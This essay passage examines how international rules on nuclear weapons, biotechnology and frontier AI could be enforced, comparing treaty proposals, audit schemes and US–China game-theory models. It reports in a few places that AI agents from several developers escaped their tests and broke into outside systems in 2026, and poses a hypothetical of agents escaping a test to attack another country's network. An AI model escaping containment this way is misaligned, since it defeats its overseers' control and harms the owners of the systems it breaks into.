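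The winner of a trade dispute has to impose the penalty itself, which is of little use to a small country. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators let it retaliate by suspending American copyrights and patents, up to a value of $21 million a year, because tariffs would mostly have raised prices for Antiguans. More than ten years later, Antigua had not suspended any, and the United States had not complied.

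The WTO's rule that retaliation cannot exceed the harm done would also work badly for weapons or frontier AI. Downs and colleagues showed that a punishment deters only if the violator loses at least as much from it as it gained from the violation. A secret training run might benefit its owner greatly before it had harmed anyone else, so a penalty equal to the harm could be zero.

### The Baruch Plan

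In January 1946 the first resolution of the UN General Assembly created a commission on atomic energy. It was to propose ways to rid national arsenals of atomic weapons and to protect states that complied, through inspection and other safeguards. The United States was the only country with the bomb, so the talks depended on what it would offer.

A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, worked out a plan by March. The committee's main scientific adviser was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. It doubted that inspectors could keep up with governments that ran their own nuclear plants, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material.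 Governments and companies would keep the safer work, such as medical research.

International ownership would have made breaches easy to recognise. Any uranium plant that did not belong to the authority would have been illegal, whatever its purpose, so nobody would have had to judge its owner's intentions, as inspectors of biological laboratories must. The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have been alerted and would still have had plants on theirs.

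President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch added penalties for violators. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that these must be swift and certain. Offences would include possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the whole system was working.

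Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. Baruch had asked for global enforcement, but Gromyko's plan left each government to punish violators under its own laws and kept the veto.

The Soviet Union had good reason to fear losing its veto. The Security Council then had 11 members and needed seven votes for a decision. The Soviet government could usually count on only two votes, its own and Poland's. Without the veto, the United States and its friends could have condemned it whenever they chose.

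At the end of December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council asked the commission to keep working, but the two sides came no closer to agreement. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports, so the Council forwarded them to the General Assembly. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

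The order of the steps was probably a bigger obstacle than the veto. Soviet leaders would have had to open their mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs and the knowledge to make more. The Americans also tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. But Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in 1945 and might have refused any plan that stopped it.

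Acheson thought the demand about the veto was unnecessary and provocative. If a great power seized the authority's plants, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a voting rule would not make that decision easier. He seems to have been right about great powers, but the veto makes a large practical difference when the violator is a weaker state with a powerful ally, such as Syria under Assad.

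### Audits for AI

[Re]Group Playbook suggests exploring an "ICAO for AI". At the Chicago conference that created ICAO, the Americans wanted freedom for their airlines to compete, while the British wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The delegates never really settled this and left landing rights to deals between countries, but they did agree on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. For AI, a forum open to all countries could likewise work on common technical rules, while smaller groups argued over export controls and access to computing.

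The newsletter also recommends copying how aviation learns from accidents. Pilots, airlines and manufacturers report near misses without fear that the reports will be used against them in court, although regulators still punish gross negligence. AI companies might be more open about failed tests under a similar rule.

Aviation is a weaker model for limits on what companies may build. A pilot who ignores air traffic control endangers his own plane, and an airline from a badly regulated country may lose its landing rights. An AI developer could gain a lead over its rivals by ignoring a limit. Other governments could ban its products, but that would not affect a system it used only in its own laboratories.

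Some proposals give the auditors more power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which any developer using more than a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits of its models, information security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Most such institutes belong to national governments, so American officials would probably still have to enforce an order for an American company to pause.

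OpenAI's leaders have proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA, which could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies deploy them. The agency would leave other questions to individual countries. [Re]Group Playbook objects that people can copy and modify software so easily that nuclear-style verification is nearly impossible. This is true of finished models, but it is too pessimistic about the largest training runs, because they still need many thousands of chips that inspectors can count.

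*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier systems in ways that independent auditors can check. Auditors can only report a breach, so a government has to act to stop the company. If restraint is in both countries' interest, each has a reason to discipline its own companies, because failing to do so may lead the other to abandon restraint.

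Whether a government has reason to show restraint depends on what it expects to gain by cheating. In the repeated game described earlier, the promise of restraint broke down once a cheater had a large enough chance of winning for good. Good audits could lower that chance by exposing cheating sooner, but they would not deter a government that expected to win before its rival could respond.

### Treaties that settle the powers later

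Negotiators can also postpone deciding who enforces the rules. *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013), a sketch from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposed a single treaty for technologies such as bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. These technologies can all be developed anywhere in the world and raise many of the same policy problems.

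Wilson and Baum mainly compared forums for negotiating the treaty. The UN General Assembly produces the most global treaties, but only governments and certain UN bodies can put a subject on its agenda. UNESCO usually prefers soft law, and the World Health Organization's mandate does not cover AI. Wilson and Baum favoured a new body that would study the technologies first and draft a treaty later. They cited the International Union for Conservation of Nature as a precedent. It includes both governments and private groups, and it drafted the treaty on trade in endangered species.

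The sketch does not specify who would inspect, who would judge violations or what the penalties would be. A new forum might be a better place to discuss these questions, but its members would be the same governments that have argued for decades about inspecting biological laboratories.

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas consider a framework convention, a broad first treaty whose parties add detailed duties in later protocols. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. In 1985 they agreed in general terms to cooperate and do research, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals and limited trade in them.

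A framework convention can remain vague if its protocols are weak or never adopted. Villalobos and Maas therefore favour a hybrid, which would cover AI broadly but include specific duties from the start on issues where governments already agree. It would also set out how the parties would carry out those duties. For everything else, a later protocol would have to settle who inspects, who decides whether there has been a breach, and what happens if there has.

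The hybrid would produce something useful sooner, but governments agree most easily on duties that require little of them. It might start with reporting accidents and leave limits on AI training to a later protocol that is never agreed. Ullah and Sohail (2025), in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, call for a binding treaty with tiered duties, sector-specific annexes and a Global AI Observatory. They argue that it would stop companies from moving to countries with weaker safeguards and give poorer countries a say in the rules.

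### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, has published a much more forceful design. MIRI considers superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, a threat to human survival. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would stop the development of superintelligence until researchers knew how to make it safe, which could take decades.

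The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections. The agreement would cover both computing and research:

- **Training.** Nobody could train a system with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would not.
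- **Chips.** Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, until chips could report their own use reliably. States would also have to monitor the supply chain that makes the chips, as MIRI's *Summary* explains.
- **Research.** Governments would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

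The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times as much computing as it allows, and the earlier example of a training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would use 500 times as much. The limit on unmonitored chips is reasonably consistent with the upper limit. At the speed assumed in that example, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and almost five years to reach the upper one.

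Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better training methods would let a small group of chips produce a more dangerous system. The research limits are the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can work on an algorithm without a data centre, and inspectors would have to decide which ideas were dangerous enough to forbid.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The researchers therefore propose that the coalition use export controls, sanctions and visa bans to put pressure on non-members as well as violators, and disrupt the dangerous project as a last resort. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher listed destroying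 a violator's infrastructure as a possible measure. If the coalition asked the Security Council to authorise an armed attack, Britain, France or Russia could veto it.

Baruch wanted to take the veto away from the great powers. Even without a veto, neither member of a two-country council could outvote the other unless the accused had to abstain. If the United States or China cheated, the other could resume its own AI training, impose sanctions or attempt sabotage, much as it could without a council. The draft therefore gives special weight to each country's own efforts to verify what the other is doing.

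The arrangement is more realistic than Baruch's, because neither government is likely to accept being outvoted on its own security. Other countries would have less reason to like it, because the two governments would enforce it on them while being largely free of enforcement themselves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would create some risk of authoritarian power, would give up the American lead in AI, and might leak secrets, but they consider a race to superintelligence worse.

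They also hope to win over governments that worry about unemployment or misuse more than extinction. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, could make that difficult. In its preamble, the parties say they are alarmed that superintelligence would kill everyone. Many governments might accept a limit on training but refuse to sign a treaty with that statement in it.

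| Proposal | Who inspects | Who decides on a breach | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Baum | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Villalobos and Maas | Set by the convention where states already agree, otherwise by a protocol | The same | The same |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Auditors, overseen by a network of AI safety institutes | The network | A pause in development |
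| Martin and Kelly | Independent auditors | In practice, a government with power over the developer | Whatever that government is willing to impose |
| Scher and colleagues | Inspectors coordinated by a technical body; the United States and China also check for themselves | The Executive Council | Sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption of the project |

None of these designs goes as far as the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have run the dangerous nuclear plants itself. The proposal by Scher and colleagues comes closest because inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips, but the chips would still have national owners.

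### The cloning treaty that became a declaration

The UN's attempt to ban human cloning did not get as far as designing an inspectorate. A 2003 decision, passed by one vote, suspended the talks for two years, but the General Assembly shortened the delay to one. When the talks resumed in 2004, Costa Rica, with American support, proposed a ban on all human cloning, while Belgium proposed a ban on cloning babies that would let each country decide about cloning embryos for research.

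Neither group could get a treaty that the other would join, so in November 2004 they agreed to write a declaration instead. The UN General Assembly adopted it in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Some governments read that wording as a complete ban, while others thought it left room for research. Britain voted against the declaration and said its research policy would not change. The declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections or penalties.

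Almost every government taking part opposed cloning babies, yet they never turned that agreement into global law. This supports Villalobos and Maas's advice to begin with the issues on which states agree. But negotiators can set a dispute aside only if both sides believe that doing so will not decide it, and the supporters of a complete ban thought Belgium's proposal would legitimise creating embryos in order to destroy them.

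### Two more years on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons have lasted longer. The UN investigator Christof Heyns raised the subject in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, and discussions began the next year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation said in an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. In November, governments instead gave their experts two more years and left open whether any agreement would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity, according to Anews. The committee wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly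 target people, and restrictions on the rest.

Even with a binding text, compliance might be hard to verify. A software update could let a remotely piloted drone choose its own targets without changing how it looks, so an inspector would need access to its code. Militaries guard that code closely, and Russia or the United States could use the consensus rule to block any inspections.

The 163 states that asked for negotiations could write a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s after similar talks under it disappointed them. They could then include inspections without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.

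### The proposals at the UN in September 2026

Almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, according to an internal UN report that [Re]Group Playbook cites. Their proposals differed widely:

- Türkiye called for a UN convention and Singapore for a framework convention.
- Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and reporting of incidents.
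- Britain proposed global principles, and the secretary-general a framework for assessing risks.
- Austria wanted an instrument on autonomous weapons.

The declaration led by Finland and Norway, which more than 30 countries backed according to the newsletter, calls for AI to stay under human direction and control. It urges governments to build on existing UN bodies and to consider whether they need a new institution.

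Mandatory testing comes closest to enforcement, because someone would have to check the results and decide what to do about a failure. Principles and risk assessments are easier for governments to accept because they leave those decisions to each country.

Governments also disagree about the purpose of a treaty. Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, recalled that some developing countries suspected that talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology. They feared another treaty as unequal as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dwan now sees more agreement on managing risks, but a council of only the United States and China could revive the suspicion.

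The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026 and the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance for May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging arrangement in which the UN would help governments coordinate, standards bodies would write technical requirements, governments would enforce them, and independent evaluators would check compliance. This is close to the aviation model, but it still has no equivalent of ICAO's audits to show whether each national regulator is doing its job.

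### The United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can inspect the other's command systems, so the agreement relies on trust and on their shared interest in avoiding an accidental war.

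In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

An incident channel could be valuable even without any power to punish. If AI agents escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese network, a quick explanation might stop China from treating the attack as deliberate. Regular talks could also let officials work out what evidence each side would need to trust a limit on training.

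The nuclear precedent suggests that such a limit could take years. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons nine years later, in 1972. Satellites might no longer be able to find a run equivalent to today's after only two and a half to four years.

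## The argument for global enforcement, premise by premise

Governments could take years to negotiate an international enforcer, and each would have to give up some control over its own laboratories and companies. The argument that they should do so anyway has five premises:

1. Some uses of biogenetics and AI could cause harm that crosses borders and that nobody can undo.
2. Everyone's safety then depends on the least careful state capable of causing that harm.
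3. If each state polices itself, some such state will be careless or will cheat.
4. A global enforcer could detect and deter this.
5. The enforcer's costs and dangers are smaller than the harm it would avert.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The premises are also not equally plausible for biotechnology and AI.

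| Premise | Engineered pathogens | Heritable editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Irreversible harm across borders | True of contagious ones | Mostly false | Possible, but experts dispute how likely |
| 2. The least careful state decides | Partly true, since vaccines also help | False | Close to true, since few states are capable |
| 3. Self-policing leaves a gap | True | True | Probably true |
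| 4. An enforcer could close it | True of large state programmes | Little gain over national regulators | Doubtful for the United States and China |
| 5. The price is worth paying | Probably, for limited inspections | No | Depends on the danger and on the enforcer's powers |

### Harm that spreads and cannot be undone

A contagious virus is the clearest case for premise 1. It copies itself and crosses borders with travellers, and whoever released it cannot retrieve it. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and the virus still circulates. Anthrax, which leaked at Sverdlovsk, fits the premise much less well because it rarely spreads between people.

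A badly edited embryo can grow into a person who is ill for life and passes the edit to descendants, so the harm may be permanent. But the edit does not spread like an infection. If a person carries it in one of their two copies of a gene and has two children, on average one child inherits it, so the edit becomes no more common from one generation to the next. It would endanger other countries only if the disputed argument about a new human species were correct.

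The incidents of 2026 show that harm from AI can cross borders, but engineers could repair the systems that the agents broke into. A developer cannot recall a model that the public has downloaded, although the damage depends on what the model can do. Some researchers think people could permanently lose control of a superintelligent system, while others consider this far-fetched. Premise 1 requires only that such harm is possible, which is hard to rule out. Its probability matters much more for premise 5.

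### The least careful state

Suppose that 20 states could cause a disaster, and that each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If one state becomes careless and its chance rises to 10%, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁹ × 0.90, or about 26%.

| Situation | Chance of a disaster in one year | In ten years |
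|---|---|---|
| All 20 states at 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 19 states at 1%, one at 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 19 states at zero, one at 10% | 10% | 65% |
| 19 states at 1%, the careless one brought to zero | 17% | 85% |

Even if the other 19 states had perfect controls, everybody would still face a 10% risk each year, and those states could do nothing more at home to reduce it. Premise 2 is right about this, but the last row shows that it is overstated. Removing the careless state's risk would bring the total down only to 17%, because the 19 small risks add up. Inspectors should go to the careless state first, since it is about as dangerous as ten careful ones, but most of the danger would remain if they went nowhere else.

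The premise is closer to true when fewer states are capable. With only two, one with a 1% risk and the other with a 10% risk, the total risk is 10.9%, nearly all of it from the careless one. Frontier AI resembles this case, though it is less obvious which country is the careless one. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta as companies whose agents escaped their tests and broke into outside systems in 2026. All four are American or have American owners, though Chinese companies may have had similar failures without disclosing them.

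In biology, countries can also protect themselves with vaccines and early detection, so their safety does not depend entirely on how careful their neighbours are. A country that puts others at risk may need help more than punishment. As long as smallpox survived in one country, it could return to the others. The World Health Organization responded largely by getting vaccine, money and staff to the countries that still had the disease, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

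Premise 2 fails for heritable editing. A reckless clinic abroad can undermine a national ban by attracting patients, but it does not make people who stay at home less safe.

### Would the United States and China hold back by themselves?

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme supports premise 3. The premise is also plausible for heritable editing, because many countries have no clear law against it. Frontier AI has no comparable record of compliance, so the dispute is mainly about what governments have to gain.

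Martin and Kelly think mutual restraint suits both the United States and China, but many people in Washington disagree. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

#### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would build AI regardless of what the other did. Some writers think the AI race is a stag hunt instead, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter will stay for the stag if they expect the other to stay, and will otherwise go after a rabbit. Fortune (2026) describes AI competition in these terms, and in its account the stag is partly avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as a military escalation that begins because one side overestimates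 the threat from the other.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, shows when each description is correct. Suppose that the first country to build superintelligence loses control of it with probability p, which is a disaster for everyone and costs D. Otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses L. If neither builds, both get zero. A country whose rival pauses can expect this from building:

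(1 − p) × W − p × D

Pausing is at least as good when this is zero or less, which means when

p ≥ W ÷ (W + D)

The threshold is 10% if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it.

The threshold does not depend on L, so even a great fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But fear of losing affects how much a country must trust its rival. If the rival builds, building is always better than pausing in this model, because it gives the country an even chance of winning. A country should therefore pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The level of confidence it needs follows from the same payoffs, with W set at 1 and D at 9.

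| Chance of disaster | Best choice if the rival pauses | Confidence needed if losing costs 1 | If losing costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Build | No level is enough | No level is enough |
| 10% | Either | 100% | 100% |
| 12% | Pause | 81% | 93% |
| 20% | Pause | 44% | 71% |
| 50% | Pause | 11% | 27% |

Only punishment or a change in beliefs would produce restraint in the upper part of the table, while good verification might be enough in the lower part. According to the essay, a treaty in a stag hunt would not strictly need enforcement, because neither side wants to cheat once it is sure the other won't.

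The model assumes that both governments agree about the danger, but they may not. If American leaders put the chance of disaster at 3% and Chinese leaders put it at 20%, the Americans would build even if China paused. China would expect this and build too. A leader might also value winning as much as he feared disaster, which would put the threshold at 50%. One reader of the essay suggested a possible reason, which is that superintelligence could offer people in power a far longer life.

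*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a similar result with a different model. In this model, one of two countries is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The countries choose only whether to develop it at a normal pace or to go faster and neglect the risks. If both think the advantage of being first outweighs the risks of haste, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If both think the risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, although they may still race.

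*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single-round game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. Repeating the game and allowing for surprise weapons or a first strike make the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time and threaten both countries.

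The disagreement is therefore mostly about what leaders believe, which game theory cannot settle. Even if Martin and Kelly are right about what serves each country best, premise 3 could still be true, because one government that thinks otherwise is enough. The American government's public position currently makes this likely. Trump rejected international cooperation on AI in his speech to the General Assembly in September 2026, according to The Indian Express.

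#### The case for racing

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make a fuller case for racing. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They add that China would benefit from slowing everyone else because it is behind. They also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. They want the United States to go as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise.

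The Soviet record gives some support to their warning about cheating. That warning could be a reason to demand better verification, but they go too far and treat verification as hopeless. They say inspectors could not usefully count computing power, yet their own policy depends on governments knowing where advanced chips go. Blocking exports requires less information than proving that nobody is training a forbidden model, but a government that can track chips well enough to deny them to a rival has much of what it needs to count them.

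There is also evidence that the United States could slow down without falling behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work. Chinese companies save effort by training on the outputs of American models and copying methods that have already worked. If American companies held back each new model for six months, their rivals would have about six months' less progress to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without an agreement, although limits on computing power would shrink its lead.

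If this is right, one of the two capable states could safely be careful whatever the other did. But American leaders might never feel that their lead was large enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. An article in Lawfare argues, contrary to the usual reasoning, that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both countries would then get powerful AI at about the same time and neither could dominate the other.

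### Who could make either of them stop?

In biology, premise 4 is only partly true, because inspectors would probably miss a lone scientist. An embryo clinic is easier to deter, since its doctors could lose their licences, but it is no easier for a foreign inspector to catch, because the evidence is in private medical records. A national regulator that already licenses the clinic could get access to those records more easily.

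Detecting violations of a treaty on frontier AI has to start with each government monitoring its own companies. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two rivals who first decide how closely to supervise their own AI companies and then choose in each round whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they are complying. The United States and China have begun to acquire this kind of control, though mainly to keep their best models away from each other. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes how the United States uses export controls as an unofficial licensing system for AI models, and how China is moving towards something similar.

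Detecting a violation deters cheating only if there is still time to punish it. RAND's researchers find that fear of a shared catastrophe discourages some cheating, but not cheating meant to reach AGI first. The threat of punishment also weakens as AGI approaches, because fewer rounds remain in which to impose it. A permanent advantage creates the same weakness in the repeated game. The researchers suggest that countries agree early to make their position after AGI depend on their conduct before it. A cheater might, for example, forfeit a promised share of the benefits. But a country whose AI gave it overwhelming power could take what it wanted, so such an agreement would work only if the winner still needed other countries.

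No institution can coerce the United States or China. Each can veto Security Council action, and neither has offered to give up its veto. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China endorsed multilateral oversight at the same meeting. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls this a reversal of their positions two years earlier. The two countries' new dialogue on AI has no means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

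The United States and China can put pressure on each other. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The United States could apply considerable pressure, since 80,000 Hours estimates that it has about 16 times China's AI computing power, though shares reported in The Korea Times imply about five times. But China can withhold rare earths, and a government under pressure may prefer to build its own chip industry.

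The other possibility is force. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that rivals who see American AI as a severe enough threat become more likely to take extreme preventive action, even if the threat is not technically real. It proposes that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. RAND has designed a game called Breakwater to study when such rivals might turn to cyberattacks or military strikes. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) warns that these attacks could escalate into war. An attack might stop one data centre but leave both countries less safe.

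Wagman (2026) thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes (*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*). The two governments would still have to apply those brakes to each other. Premise 4 is therefore much stronger for other countries, which depend on American or Chinese suppliers, than for the two countries that matter most. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit, they could probably impose it on almost everyone else.

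### What an enforcer would cost

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis rests on two gaps, one in policing individuals and the other in controlling states. According to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post that reproduces his conclusion, he argues that humanity stays exposed to a sufficiently dangerous invention until both gaps are closed. He calls this a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and surveillance, meaning that other reasons may outweigh it.

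Bostrom is more cautious than many of his critics suggest. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay about his paper, one reader points out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only in an extreme case, where a biological technique would let a single attacker kill billions. Bostrom also says that the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance roughly matches the probability of his hypothesis.

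A calculation with invented numbers shows why that qualification matters. Suppose an enforcer would reduce the chance of a disaster this century by 20 percentage points if the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, and would achieve nothing otherwise. Suppose the enforcer also adds a 3-point chance of a lasting world tyranny, which would be twice as bad as the disaster. The added risk of tyranny is then as bad as 6 points of disaster risk.

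| Chance that the hypothesis is true | Disaster averted | Tyranny added, weighted | Is the enforcer worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 6 points | Yes |
| 30% | 6 points | 6 points | Break-even |
| 20% | 4 points | 6 points | No |

Nobody has a reliable figure for any column. Two people who share the same values could easily reach opposite conclusions.

#### Self-government

A global rule takes decisions away from national voters, who cannot repeal it at the next election. But a country's neighbours have no vote over its laboratories either, and they suffer if a virus escapes. This reply is convincing wherever premise 1 holds. It does not support a global ban on heritable editing. The patients in that case live under laws that their own country can change, so its voters have a much better claim to decide.

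#### Rules made by the powerful

The countries best able to enforce a rule are also best able to write it in their own favour. Hatz notes that AI plans built around a "club" of advanced states risk widening the gap between those states and the rest, and critics say the same of the nuclear treaties. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, warns that the United States could use the language of arms control to preserve its lead. Dodge and Hochberg fear instead that China would write the rules through the World AI Cooperation Organization it proposed in 2025.

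Negotiators can answer this objection by applying the same limits to everyone and sharing the benefits, as the Montreal Protocol did when rich countries paid poorer ones to replace CFCs. That worked when the rich countries had cheap substitutes. It is harder to imagine the United States paying to help China catch up in AI, or accepting an inspectorate it could not influence, so for AI the objection is still largely unanswered. The two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose would limit American and Chinese training too, but would give every other country little say.

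#### A mistake that everyone makes at once

Under a single global rule, countries can no longer learn from each other's errors. If every country had banned mitochondrial replacement, the eight births in Newcastle would not have happened, and nobody could have learned from them. A worldwide limit on AI training might likewise delay medical discoveries, and people would have no unrestricted country to compare against.

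Treaties can include an expiry date, but one government with a veto could then end a rule by blocking its renewal. If the rule instead continues until the parties repeal it, one government can keep it forever. The choice depends on whether it would be worse to lose a rule that is still needed or to keep one that isn't. For contagious pathogens, it is probably safer to keep the rule in place. A ban on heritable editing should lapse unless governments renew it, because the danger may shrink as the technique improves.

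#### Tyranny

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant preferred a federation of free states to a single world monarchy, which he expected to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that such a despotism might not collapse. Past totalitarian governments weakened partly because their leaders and citizens could see richer, freer countries abroad, and a world government would have no such competitors. Bostrom admits a similar danger, that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

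The usual reply is that an inspectorate is far from a world government. The chemical weapons inspectorate has no soldiers, and in decades of nuclear inspections, states have ignored the IAEA much more often than they have feared it. An agency that can only inspect and report could leak secrets or favour friendly governments, but it could not take over a country by force.

That reply answers the objection to premise 5 but undermines premise 4. An enforcer too weak to become a tyrant is also too weak to stop the United States or China. One strong enough to stop them would need more power than either, and nobody could then stop the enforcer. Defenders of the argument have to assume the agency has the same amount of power when they discuss its dangers as when they discuss its benefits.

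### National policing with international backup

A middle position does without a strong global enforcer and leaves most enforcement to national governments. They would continue to license laboratories and AI developers, inspect them and prosecute offenders. An international body would check that they were doing so and step in only when a government could not or would not. The International Criminal Court works on this principle. It can try a suspect for crimes such as genocide only if the countries with jurisdiction are unwilling or unable to do so themselves. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the court.

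For dangerous pathogens, international auditors could examine national regulators, as they do in aviation, and inspectors could visit a site when another government had evidence against it. Countries with weak regulators would get money and training first. If a government still refused to act, others could cut off supplies of equipment and synthetic DNA.

Heritable editing needs much less international enforcement. Governments could share medical records of any children born from edited embryos and prosecute their own citizens who go abroad to evade the law. The argument for a global enforcer fails here at premises 1 and 2, so international support should consist of helping national prosecutors.

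For frontier AI, RAND's researchers recommend that governments treat chip registries, licensing, audits and incident reports as part of national security, because these produce the evidence that an agreement between rivals would need. They also suggest helping a rival supervise its own companies, through technical assistance or shared monitoring, since an agreement is possible only if the country that has more to lose from openness can accept it. Other countries could add pressure by refusing to buy from developers that avoid inspection.

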